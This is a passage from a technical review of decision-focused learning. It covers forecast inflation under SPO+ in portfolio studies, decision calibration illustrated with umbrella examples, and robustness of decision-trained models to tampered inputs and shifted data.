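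In the paper's example, someone can take either, both or neither of two items, whose true costs are 2 and −5. The best choice is to take only the second. Forecasts of (−1, 1) and (5, −11) have the same squared error, 45. The first forecast leads to taking only the wrong item, for a regret of 7. The second more than doubles both costs but still leads to the best choice, so its regret is zero.

Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues used this idea to build the ranking losses in the seven-problem benchmark, which compare actions from a stored list. The pairwise loss adds a penalty for every action that the forecast ranks above the best one. This loss is 4 for the first forecast and 0 for the second. The listwise loss converts the predicted costs of the stored actions into probabilities that each action is the best, and compares them with probabilities calculated from the true costs.

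These losses rank whole actions, which here would be portfolios, while the scores in Wang and Hasuike's analysis rank single assets. The two rankings agree on the best choice when only return matters, because the best portfolio is then a single asset. With a risk penalty, the best portfolio depends on the gaps between the forecasts as well as their order.

### Large forecasts and constant trading

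Wang and Hasuike used three sets of assets: the stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, eight exchange-traded funds (ETFs) covering broad markets and asset classes, and ten ETFs covering mostly US sectors and investment styles. They simulated monthly rebalancing from 2020 to 2026. Each month, they fitted a new linear model to nine months of data and used another three months to choose its settings.

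On the Dow stocks, average monthly turnover was about 95% at every level of risk aversion from 0.1 to 50, so almost the whole portfolio changed each time. Turnover was about 84% for the broad ETFs and 86% to 88% for the sector ETFs. The decision-focused forecasts also fluctuated far more than actual returns or the forecasts of a model trained for accuracy. Wang and Hasuike conclude that the outputs are better understood as scores that lead to decisions than as calibrated forecasts.

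But their results also show that inflation is not the main reason for the trading. At the lowest risk aversion, the two-stage portfolios had a turnover of 93%, 83% and 90% on the three sets of assets, nearly the same as the SPO+ portfolios. Raising risk aversion to 50 didn't reduce the volatility of either method's portfolios much. On the Dow stocks, annual volatility only fell from 35% to 32% with SPO+ and stayed at 29% with two-stage training, while it fell from 46% to 16% for a portfolio based on historical average returns. Even the two-stage forecasts, which were trained for accuracy on nine months of noisy data, were probably large and unstable enough to outweigh the risk penalty.

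SPO+ also did not reliably earn more than two-stage training. At the lowest risk aversion, it lost 0.3% a year on the Dow stocks, while two-stage training gained 3.1%. On the broad ETFs, SPO+ gained 11.1% and two-stage training lost 4.1%. On the sector ETFs, SPO+ gained 1.4% and two-stage training gained 9.3%. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (Wang and Hasuike, 2026), which covers an earlier test by the same researchers, reported a clearer advantage for SPO+ on US ETFs from 2016 to 2024. With an optimizer that considered only return, SPO+ earned 14.1% a year, compared with 9.0% for two-stage training, but its returns were more volatile.

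In that test, some versions occasionally put most of the money into a single asset. *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) studied this concentration using daily returns of Dow and S&P 100 stocks. Each stock was capped at 1/k of the portfolio, which forces the optimizer to hold at least k stocks. With decision-focused training, the portfolio held exactly k stocks at every level of risk aversion. When the forecasts were trained for accuracy and there was no cap, the average number of stocks rose from 1.4 to 4.0 as risk aversion increased.

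Lee and colleagues also found that as they gave the decision loss more weight in training, forecast error rose, and the model increasingly overestimated the returns of the stocks it selected and underestimated the rest. When they trained the model on the decision loss alone, its forecasts for the three stocks with the largest average holdings were too high by 0.5 to 1.5. If these figures are ordinary fractional returns, the model overstated one-day returns by 50 to 150 percentage points.

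### Why the forecasts grow

Under certain conditions, SPO+ recovers the average return, so its theory doesn't predict inflation. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends that theory to limited data and shows when a low SPO+ loss guarantees low regret. But a guarantee about regret doesn't limit the size of the forecasts. ("Calibration" in the title refers to the relation between the two losses, not to agreement between forecasts and outcomes.)

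The portfolio studies don't isolate the cause of the inflation, so the following explanations are inferences. The ranking of adjusted scores can't fully explain the inflation, because the optimizer ranks accuracy-trained forecasts the same way.

One likely cause is fitting a limited model to a few noisy months. Suppose one stock beats another by 20 percentage points in some month, mostly by luck. If portfolios are chosen on return alone, SPO+ penalizes forecasting a gap of less than 10 points for that month, half the actual gap, but doesn't penalize forecasting too large a gap. Squared error would also pull the forecasts towards the 20-point gap, but it would penalize them for overshooting it. A linear model that ranks the stocks correctly in most training months can therefore inflate its forecasts with little increase in SPO+ loss.

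Skewed returns also violate the theorem's conditions, but they don't necessarily lead to large forecasts. *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (2020) shows that SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision when the mean and the median have opposite signs. This happened to the driver choosing between the tunnel and the bypass, but there the SPO+ forecast for the tunnel was too low, at 19.5 minutes compared with an average of 21.

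The quadratic risk term should actually restrain the forecasts. Lee and colleagues show that if shares can take any value, even negative ones, the slope of decision quality with respect to the forecasts is

(1/2λ)Σ⁻¹(μ − μ̂)

where μ is the true return and μ̂ the forecast. They attribute the biases to Σ⁻¹, which makes the training signal for one stock depend on the errors for others. However, this slope is zero only when the forecast equals the true return, so a sufficiently flexible model would still learn the average.

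The limits on the shares are a more plausible cause. In the two-asset example, a forecast gap of 5 points already puts everything into the second asset. Widening the gap further doesn't change the portfolio, so the decision loss is flat, as it was for the power plant at capacity. Jeon and colleagues found that the decision loss in a portfolio problem was nearly flat in most directions, which fits this explanation.

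The size of the training steps may also matter. The slope of SPO+ is a difference between two portfolios, so it can be as large for a small forecast error as for a big one, whereas the slope of squared error shrinks as the forecast approaches the truth. When typical returns are only 1% or 2%, steps that are too large could keep pushing the forecasts far past the true returns.

SPO+ doesn't always lead to high turnover. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation*, Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano (2026) measured an average monthly turnover of 0.17 and 0.32 for SPO+ on two sets of ETFs, compared with 1.14 and 1.22 for two-stage training, where replacing the whole portfolio counts as 2. They trained on four years of data, started from an already fitted model, took small steps and turned the risk penalty into a constraint during training. Any of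 these differences could explain the lower turnover. On one of the two sets, SPO+ still had a worse balance of return and risk than two-stage training.

### Clipping, rescaling and partial trading

Wang and Hasuike tried three remedies that leave the training unchanged. Clipping lowers forecasts above 10% to 10% and raises those below −10% to −10%. Rescaling stretches or shrinks each month's forecasts so that they range from exactly −10% to 10%. Partial trading starts with equal shares and moves the portfolio only a tenth of the way towards the optimizer's target each month. The table gives the results for the Dow stocks at the lowest risk aversion. The Sharpe ratio is the annual return divided by its volatility.

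| Method | Annual return | Volatility | Monthly turnover | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | −0.3% | 35.1% | 95.7% | −0.01 |
| SPO+, clipped | 1.6% | 18.1% | 59.5% | 0.09 |
| SPO+, rescaled | −4.5% | 35.0% | 95.7% | −0.13 |
| SPO+, partial trading | 13.9% | 21.8% | 9.6% | 0.64 |
| SPO+, clipped, partial trading | 8.8% | 17.8% | 5.8% | 0.49 |
| SPO+, rescaled, partial trading | 17.3% | 21.7% | 9.5% | 0.80 |
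| Two-stage training | 3.1% | 29.5% | 93.0% | 0.10 |
| Historical average returns | 25.0% | 46.0% | 22.2% | 0.54 |

Clipping probably reduces turnover because it creates ties. If several inflated forecasts become 10%, the optimizer is less likely to replace one asset with another. Clipping also removes information about which asset is best. When Wang and Hasuike added it to partial trading, the annual return fell for all three sets of assets.

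Rescaling keeps the assets in the same order but always leaves a 20-point gap between the best and worst, even in a month when the original forecasts hardly differed. It can therefore inflate modest forecasts, and on its own it did not reduce turnover on the Dow stocks.

Partial trading worked best, but much of its gain probably came from lower trading costs. With a fee of 0.5% on each purchase and sale, replacing 95% of a portfolio every month costs about 11% a year. Partial trading also diversifies the portfolio by spreading the money over the targets of many past months. Wang and Hasuike didn't compare it with a portfolio that kept equal shares, or apply it to the two-stage forecasts, so it is unclear how much the SPO+ forecasts contributed to the 13.9% return.

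None of the three remedies makes the forecasts reliable estimates of expected return. Clipping reduces a 40% forecast to 10% whether the expected return is 9% or −2%, and partial trading doesn't change the forecasts.

### Keeping forecasts close to accurate ones

Another approach is to include forecast error in the training loss. On a scheduling problem, Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues combined squared error with their listwise ranking loss. As expected, giving the ranking loss more weight lowered regret but raised forecast error.

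In portfolios, the trade-off isn't always so clear. On the Dow stocks with a risk aversion of 1, Lee and colleagues measured a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 when training on accuracy, 0.76 when training on decisions, and 1.31 when training on a mixture with three quarters of the weight on decisions. The best mixture beat pure decision training at all four levels of risk aversion on the Dow stocks, and at two of four on the S&P 100. Lee and colleagues call the biases "features, not flaws", but these results suggest that the most extreme ones are often unnecessary. Their optimization left out trading costs, which could matter a lot for a portfolio that changes daily.

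Jeon and colleagues found smaller differences on their own portfolio problem. Regret, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), was 0.515 for two-stage training and 0.517 for decision-focused training. Fixed mixtures of the two ranged from 0.509 to 0.522, and their method of balancing the two gradients reached 0.504. The standard errors were about 0.01 to 0.02, so no method was clearly better than the others.

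Nosaka and colleagues instead add a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from those of a reference model. The reference can be a model trained for accuracy, but in their main tests it was one trained on decision quality, so the penalty stabilized training without tying the forecasts to actual returns. With this penalty, their method had the best Sharpe ratio on both sets of ETFs, at 1.10 and 1.14. Holding an S&P 500 fund gave a ratio of 1.04, which was higher than the ratio of any other method they trained.

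A stricter remedy limits how far each forecast can move. In *DFF*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) keep a model trained for accuracy unchanged and add a second model, trained on decisions, that multiplies each forecast by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.5, a forecast of 2% can become anything from 1% to 3%. The root mean squared error can rise by at most ε times the root mean square of the original forecasts. The method also works when the first model is a simulator or a set of decision trees that gradients can't pass through.

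Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated portfolios, simulated network-flow problems and the ride-hailing company DiDi's division of subsidies among 105 cities. Each cell below gives the regret as a percentage of the best possible result, followed by the mean squared error. The first two columns show results for neural networks, and the last two are for tree models before and after fine-tuning.

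| Problem | Network, accuracy | Network, SPO+ | Trees, accuracy | Trees, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio 1 | 14.5%; 0.29 | 14.7%; 0.50 | 16.1%; 0.32 | 16.0%; 0.34 |
| Portfolio 2 | 22.0%; 0.45 | 23.6%; 0.71 | 15.9%; 0.34 | 15.9%; 0.34 |
| Network flow 1 | 5.1%; 0.34 | 4.6%; 1.92 | 4.5%; 0.30 | 4.4%; 0.31 |
| Network flow 2 | 9.4%; 0.61 | 9.4%; 1.80 | 4.9%; 0.32 | 4.8%; 0.33 |
| DiDi subsidies | – | 2.4%; 2.04 | 2.5%; 0.45 | 2.4%; 0.49 |

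On both portfolio problems, SPO+ raised the forecast error by more than half without reducing regret. Fine-tuning barely changed the error or the regret. On the subsidy problem, fine-tuning matched the regret of SPO+ with about a quarter of the error. The subsidies' actual effects formed two clusters, which the fine-tuned forecasts reproduced and the SPO+ forecasts merged into one.

A percentage limit on how far forecasts can move suits subsidies better than stock returns, because expected returns are often close to zero. Under a 50% limit, a forecast of −0.1% could only move between −0.05% and −0.15%, so it could never become positive. The limit also keeps forecasts close to those of the original model, which may be wrong.

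When the limit suits the problem, small changes can be enough to reduce regret. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DiDi's simulator, regret fell by 24% and squared error rose by less than 1%. Allowing changes of more than 20% reduced regret only slightly more, while forecast error kept rising.

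## Calibrated forecasts that serve many decision makers

DiDi's fine-tuned forecasts stayed close to those of an accurate model, but they served only one company with one objective. Many forecasts have more users. A weather service can't train a separate model for each user, but it can try to publish calibrated forecasts, which people can act on whatever their costs are.

### One rain forecast, two users

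Suppose mornings are clear, cloudy or dark equally often, with a 10%, 30% or 80% chance of rain respectively. Carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1. Getting wet is a loss of 2 for a commuter and 5 for a violinist, because of the instrument. The commuter should therefore take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 1/2, and the violinist when it is above 1/5.

A model trained on the commuter's losses only has to put each forecast on the correct side of 50%. Forecasts of 5%, 15% and 90% do this, so they are as good for the commuter as the true probabilities. But the violinist sees 15% on cloudy mornings and leaves the umbrella at home, for an average cost of 1.5 instead of 1. The table shows the average daily cost that each forecast implies and the actual cost to each user.

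| Forecast (clear, cloudy, dark) | Commuter, implied | Commuter, actual | Violinist, implied | Violinist, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first forecast misleads even the commuter, who makes the right choices but ends up worse off than expected. The second is calibrated and serves both users. The third is also calibrated, since it rains on 40% of days, but it is worse than the first for the commuter and no better for the violinist.

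### Decision calibration

Checking the calibration of a rain forecast is fairly simple, because one can group days by the forecast and count how often it rained. It is much harder with many possible outcomes, such as seven skin conditions, because each forecast is then a list of probabilities and hardly any two patients have the same list. The data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

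Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition that covers only what decisions depend on. A forecast p̂ is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

for every loss ℓ in the set and every decision rule δ that is optimal for some loss in the set. Y is the actual outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn with the forecast probabilities. The left side is the average loss that the forecasts imply, and the right side is the average loss that the user really incurs.

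This gives users two guarantees. Acting on the forecast as if it were true leads to the loss the forecast implies, and no user in the set can do better by adopting another user's rule. The second holds because every rule's actual loss equals its implied loss, and a user's own rule has the lowest implied loss, since it picks the best action for each forecast. Both guarantees concern averages, so a hospital can rely on them across its patients but not for an individual patient.

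The condition is practical when users have only a few actions. A user with K actions divides the forecasts into K groups, one for each action. Decision calibration then requires the average forecast to match the average outcome within every group that some user could form. To correct an existing model, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm repeats these steps on data held back from training:

1. Search the possible divisions into K groups for the one with the largest total error, adding up the groups' average errors in proportion to their size.
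2. Calculate the average error in each of its groups.
3. Shift every forecast in a group by that group's average error.
4. Stop once no division has a total error above a set tolerance.

With K = 2, the search first separates the commuter's forecasts for dark mornings from the others. The forecasts for clear and cloudy mornings are 10 points too low on average, and those for dark mornings are 10 points too high.

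| Forecast | Clear | Cloudy | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 15% | 90% |
| After round 1 | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| After round 2 | 10% | 27.5% | 82.5% |
| After round 3 | 11.25% | 28.75% | 80% |
| True probability | 10% | 30% | 80% |

After one round, the violinist takes an umbrella on cloudy mornings. The largest error then halves with each further round. Every round also lowers the squared error, so the correction doesn't make the forecasts less accurate. With many outcomes, there are too many divisions to try, so the program lets each forecast belong partly to several groups and searches by gradient descent.

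Zhao and colleagues tested this on a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the original forecasts usually implied much lower losses than the hospital would have incurred. After correction, the implied and actual losses almost matched. The researchers also tried 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. The gap between implied and actual loss shrank within about five rounds, and by more than with Dirichlet calibration, an existing method. The decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points.

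On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the correction still helped with 1,000 classes, but less than with 10. In both tests, it mainly helped users anticipate their losses more accurately. The tests used random loss functions, which may not resemble those of real users, and Zhao and colleagues compared their correction only with other calibration methods, not with decision-focused learning.

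### How much miscalibration can cost

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure what a user loses by trusting a miscalibrated forecast. The loss is how much higher the user's payoff would be if each forecast value were replaced by how often the event occurred when that value was forecast. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

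Miscalibration may not affect a particular user's decisions. In Hu and Wu's example, the forecast chance of rain is 40% on half of the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% would make the same decisions with the corrected forecasts. But someone with a threshold of 30% would carry an umbrella on the 40% days, when the true 20% chance of rain doesn't justify it.

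The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between forecast and frequency, here 0.2. Hu and Wu show that CDL is at least the square of this error and at most twice it. For the forecasts of 5%, 15% and 90%, the average gap is 0.1, so CDL is between 0.01 and 0.2. The violinist loses 0.17 a day, or 0.03 once the costs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A forecast can be very close to calibrated and still have a high CDL. Suppose a forecaster gives a 49.9% chance of rain on every dry day and 50.1% on every rainy day, a case similar to one in Gopalan and Hu's *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025). If it rains on half the days, moving each forecast by a tenth of a point, to 50%, makes it calibrated, so "smooth" measures of calibration give the original forecasts a very low error. But someone who takes the forecasts at face value gains almost nothing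 from them, even though knowing what the two values mean would let them predict the weather perfectly. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) therefore warns that a low smooth error does not make forecasts trustworthy for decisions.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no fixed amount of data is enough to estimate CDL reliably for every forecaster, even roughly. Estimation becomes feasible if the comparison allows only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. The paper also proves that isotonic regression, a standard method, produces one corrected forecast that serves every user nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for that user.

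### Acting cautiously on partly calibrated forecasts

A user may know only that a forecast is partly calibrated. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies a cautious user who picks the decision rule with the best worst case across all relations between forecasts and outcomes that fit the known guarantee. If the guarantee is only that the forecasts are right on average over all days, this user ignores the daily forecast and acts on the overall average, so the violinist would take an umbrella every day.

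A user's need for caution disappears completely once the forecast is decision calibrated for the user's problem, rather than shrinking a little with each stronger guarantee. Within each group of days that leads to the same action, the average outcome then equals the average forecast, so a user who trusts the forecast gets the same average payoff in every case that fits the guarantee. In one of those cases the forecast is exactly right, and no other rule can do better there, so trusting the forecast gives the best worst-case average payoff. The result requires payoffs that are linear in the outcome, as they are for anyone maximizing an expected payoff over a list of possible outcomes.

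One forecast can meet this condition for several users at once. To serve both the commuter and the violinist, the forecaster has to check the average error when the forecast is above and below 50%, and when it is above and below 20%.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a weaker guarantee, that forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. This holds approximately for any network with a linear final layer that is fully trained on squared error, so two-stage training often provides it without extra work. Training on decision loss alone does not ensure it. The test decisions were the capacity of a bike-sharing service and how much to invest in Californian housing. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule lowered the average payoff by 2% and 4% compared with trusting the forecast. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt a trusting user as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious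 rule raised the payoff by 5% and 7%.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The constant rain forecast of 40% increases the violinist's loss by 0.17 a day relative to the true probabilities, exactly as much as the forecast trained for the commuter does, but for a different reason. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, split regret into a part that recalibration can remove and a part, due to "grouping loss", that remains because the forecast treats different cases alike. Recalibration could remove all of the extra loss from the commuter's forecast. The violinist could also remove it without a new forecast, by learning from experience to take an umbrella at 15%. The extra loss from the constant forecast is due entirely to grouping loss, so no correction based on the forecast alone would help.

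Decision-focused learning can also cause the second kind of loss. Forecasts of 10%, 10% and 90% would also be perfect for the commuter, but nobody could use them to recover the difference between clear and cloudy mornings.

An informative but slightly miscalibrated forecast can be better for everyone than a calibrated one. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give an example where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always predicts 50%. The other correctly predicts 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the rest predicts 49% when the chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, yet no user would be better off with the first. Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing two forecasters by the largest payoff advantage one has over the other in any decision problem.

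Omniprediction is a stricter goal than calibration. It requires a single forecast to serve each user about as well as the best model in a given class, measured by that user's own losses. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) is motivated by public weather and epidemic forecasts. A constant forecast would not meet this goal if the class contained informative models. One way to achieve omniprediction is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups, such as September days or patients with a particular medical history.

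Decision-focused learning still has an advantage when a model is too limited to serve every decision maker well, the same kind of misspecification that made it useful on the benchmark problems. Suppose a model can give only two different rain forecasts. It would be calibrated if it forecast 20% on clear and cloudy mornings and 80% on dark ones, and also if it forecast 10% on clear mornings and 55% on cloudy and dark ones.

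| Forecast (clear, cloudy, dark) | Commuter's cost | Violinist's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 80% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10%, 55%, 55% | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The first version is ideal for the commuter and the second for the violinist. They are equally well calibrated, but the first has a lower squared error because 30% and 80% are further apart than 10% and 30%. The violinist would therefore need a model trained on the violinist's own losses.

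### Combining the two

*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* trains a forecaster on a weighted sum of decision loss and the energy score, which measures the accuracy of a whole distribution. Different forecasts can have the same decision loss, but only the true distribution minimizes the expected energy score, so adding the score helps distinguish between them. In a simulated test, a model trained without the energy score still led to actions close to the best ones, but its forecast distribution became badly distorted.

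Raeth and Ludwig also tested the method on a Norwegian offshore wind farm that has to commit to its output six hours ahead. Turbines shut down in very strong winds. This is rare, but it is expensive if the operator has promised full power. With 90% of the weight on decision loss, one model's forecasts for strong winds improved by 12% on the energy score. Its decision loss in those winds fell by 11%, and the gap between predicted and actual costs shrank by 22%. Forecasts for moderately strong winds, where output is steady at its maximum, became slightly worse, and the overall decision loss hardly changed.

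On a frost-protection task in Berlin, the gap between predicted and actual costs shrank by up to about 15%. The overall decision loss again barely changed, and the energy score got worse. Frost was common in the data, so training for accuracy had probably already taught the model most of what it needed for these decisions. The gap is an imperfect measure of decision calibration because it is calculated case by case. Even a perfect forecast of a 30% chance of frost would show a gap, since frost either occurs or doesn't.

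This method still needs a separate model for each user, because each user's costs are part of the training loss. *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes another combination, which trains calibrated ranges of possible outcomes together with the decision.

A general correction to a forecast can lead to better decisions than one tailored to a particular decision. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, compared the two on a simulated controller that plans its actions from forecasts, using the same number of adjustable terms for each. The decision-specific correction lowered expected cost by 2.6%, while a general one based on the controller's circumstances lowered it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions.

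## Decision-trained models under shifted and attacked data

A model whose forecasts are calibrated on past data can still fail when conditions change or someone tampers with its inputs. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Training on decisions could make a model more vulnerable to these shifts, because its forecasts may be good only for the cases and costs it trained on.

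### Tampering with the inputs

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) compared two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods on three problems from the seven-problem benchmark: the Warcraft maps, the portfolio and the knapsack. After training, Farhat slightly changed the models' inputs in the direction that seemed likely to do the most harm, measured by forecast error in one kind of attack and by decision loss in the other. The table lists the methods whose results changed least.

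| Problem | Steadiest decisions | Steadiest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, capacity 60 | DBB, I-MLE | PFYL, MAP, two ranking losses |
| Knapsack, capacity 120 | Two-stage, QPTL, DBB, I-MLE | PFYL, MAP, two ranking losses |
| Portfolio, degree 1 | DBB, I-MLE, PFYL | PFYL, MAP |
| Portfolio, degree 16 | PFYL, listwise ranking | PFYL, listwise ranking, MAP |
| Warcraft maps | SPO+, DBB, I-MLE | PFYL, MAP |

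Two-stage training faced only the first kind of tampering, because it has no decision loss to target.

Farhat hypothesizes that models are more robust when they reach good decisions through forecasts that stay near the true values. On the portfolio and Warcraft problems, forecast errors were low and every method was fairly robust. On the knapsack problem, errors were high, and the methods that started with low regret were the most robust to tampering that targeted forecast error but the least robust to tampering that targeted decision loss.

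The two-route driver example shows that a model can have low regret without being robust. Suppose someone can falsify the reading of the conditions x by up to 0.6. With accurate readings, the line 1.5 + x always leads to the right route. But if x = 1 is read as 1.6, the forecast rises from 2.5 to 3.1, and if x = 2 is read as 1.4, it falls from 3.5 to 2.9. Both forecasts are now on the wrong side of 3, so the average regret rises from 0 to 0.5. The least-squares line's regret stays at 0.25, because it is already wrong at x = 1 and its other forecasts are too far from 3 to cross it. The line 1.5 + x still leads to no mistakes if the reading can be off by at most 0.4.

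The driver's routes can be robust here even when the forecasts are inaccurate. The absurd line −1,497 + 1,000x also crosses 3 at x = 1.5, so it leads to routes exactly as robust as those from 1.5 + x, even though falsifying the reading by 0.4 moves its forecast by 400. This means Farhat's hypothesis can't be true in general, though it might usually hold.

The experiments support it only weakly. The three problems differ in their models, data and constraints as well as in forecast error, so any of these could explain the different results. Within a single problem, the main evidence is that MAP had both the highest forecast error and the least robust decisions on the Warcraft maps. But Farhat also lists MAP among the best methods there for forecast quality, which is hard to reconcile with this. For the tampering that targeted decision loss, Farhat used each method's own surrogate to find the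 harmful direction, so a method whose surrogate gives poor directions could look robust only because the tampering was ineffective.

### A game against drifting outcomes

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, studied changes in the true values instead of the inputs. For example, a new variant of a virus could change how many hospital beds patients need. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The learner commits to a forecast ŷ, and an adversary then moves the true value y by up to r, in whichever direction makes the resulting decision worst. The adversary stands for bad luck, not for a real opponent who responds to decisions. A learner who anticipates it solves

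max over ŷ of [ min over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of f(w∗(ŷ), y + ε) ]

where f is the quality of the decision, so higher is better.

The shop loses 6 for every unit it is short and 2 for every unit left over. Suppose demand is 10 but could drift by 2 either way. If the shop orders 10, it loses 12 in the worst case, when demand is 12. If it orders 11, it loses 6 whether demand is 12 or 8, and no other order has a better worst case. The forecast that leads to this order is 11, deliberately too high. If both kinds of error cost 4 per unit, ordering 10 is already the safest choice.

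Johnson-Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. With a model flexible enough to make any forecast, anticipating the drift can help only if decision quality is asymmetric around the best decision. They also compare robust versions of the two training methods, both of which train on values that the adversary has moved. In the worst case, the robust decision-focused version never does worse than the robust two-stage version, whose loss is at most

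2L‖ŷ − y‖ + Lr

where L is the fastest rate at which decision quality can change. In the shop, L is 6. A perfect two-stage model forecasts 10, so the first term is zero and the limit is 6 × 2 = 12, exactly what the shop loses by ordering 10.

They tested all four versions on two asymmetric problems, ordering hospital beds and choosing the best items from a list, and two symmetric ones, a stock portfolio and web advertising. On the asymmetric problems, both decision-focused versions beat both two-stage versions. Ordinary decision-focused training was already fairly robust, and anticipating the drift improved bed orders significantly only when the drift was large. All four versions did about equally well on advertising. The robust versions did better on the portfolio, probably because the models weren't perfectly flexible. The theory doesn't predict this result. The robust models were trained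 with the same size of drift as in the test, which a hospital would not know in advance.

The decision-focused models had higher forecast errors on all four problems, and on the hospital problem they overestimated the demand for beds. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Farhat's hypothesis, although that hypothesis concerns tampering with inputs. Overestimating demand provides a reserve of beds, which helps when a shortage is the worse mistake but not if empty beds become the bigger problem.

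### Which shifts change a decision

Many shifts make forecasts worse without affecting any decision. If the variable route's cost at x = 3 rises from 12 to 17, the driver should still take the fixed route. But a much smaller change in its cost at x = 2, from 4 to 2.5, makes the variable route the better choice.

| Shift | Squared error of 0.2 + 3.2x | Regret of 0.2 + 3.2x | Regret of 1.5 + x | Wasserstein distance | Decision-focused distance |
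|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 to 17 at x = 3 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 to 2.5 at x = 2 | 6.7 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The Wasserstein distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It pairs the cases in one distribution with those in the other so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. By this measure the first shift is more than three times as large as the second. Liu describes an alternative that replaces the distance between two cost vectors a and b with the decision loss ℓ(a, b), the loss from acting on a when the true costs are b:

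D(μ, ν) = min over pairings of the average of ℓ(a, b)

Here μ is the old distribution of cost vectors and ν is the new one. The first shift has a distance of zero. The second has a distance of 0.125, because one driver in four takes the fixed route at a cost of 3 when the other route would have cost 2.5.

This distance depends on the direction of the shift. If the cost at x = 2 rose from 2.5 to 4 instead, a driver who kept the old choice would lose 1 there, so the distance would be 0.25. The decision-focused distance is also much easier to estimate from data than a Wasserstein distance, whose estimation error typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of unknown costs. With the 40 edges of the grid, halving that error would take about a trillion times as much data. The rate for the decision-focused distance doesn't depend on d, because the driver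 chooses between finitely many corners.

The distance can miss harmful changes because it uses the most favourable pairing and ignores the features. Suppose the variable route now costs 4 at x = 0, 12 at x = 1, and 2 at both x = 2 and x = 3. The same four costs are still equally common, so the distance is zero. But the line 1.5 + x now leads to the wrong route every time, for an average regret of 3. Liu also describes a pessimistic version, which uses the least favourable pairing and gives 3 here. It would also give 3 if nothing had changed, so it can't detect a shift on its own.

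*What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues, 2024) defines the distance between two cases as a weighted sum of the differences in their features, their true values, and how good their best decisions are. In one example, the target is the cubic task from Shah and colleagues' tests, where each item is worth 10x³ − 6.5x. Two other datasets replace 6.5 with 0 and 12. Both are equally close to the target when the distance includes only features and values. But a decision-focused model trained on the first has no regret on the target, while one trained on the second has a regret of nearly 4.

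The researchers then trained models on one dataset, fine-tuned them on a small target dataset, and checked whether the distance between the datasets predicted the benefit. On the Warcraft maps, adding the decision term greatly improved the predictions, and the best weighting gave the true values zero weight. Because the researchers chose those weights to maximize the correlation they reported, that correlation overstates how well the method would work in practice. Fixed weights also beat the distance without the decision term once there were about 30 target cases. On an inventory problem, the decision term added little because decisions there follow closely from demand.

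Their decision term differs from decision loss. If the variable route's cost at x = 0 falls from 2 to 1, it is still the best route but costs 1 less, so their term counts a difference of 1 and Liu's measure counts none.

### Training on the worst plausible data

If nobody knows which shift will occur, one can train a model for the worst of a set of plausible shifts. This approach, called distributionally robust training, depends on how one defines the set. A common definition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but the distributions in that set in effect differ only in how often the existing training cases occur, so they can't include new cases. A set based on the Wasserstein distance can, but the resulting problem is hard to solve, and approximations to it often make the model too cautious.

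Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, search for bad cases with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the generator so that its data lead to the worst possible decisions by the current forecaster. A limit on how poorly the generator may fit the real data keeps the cases plausible.
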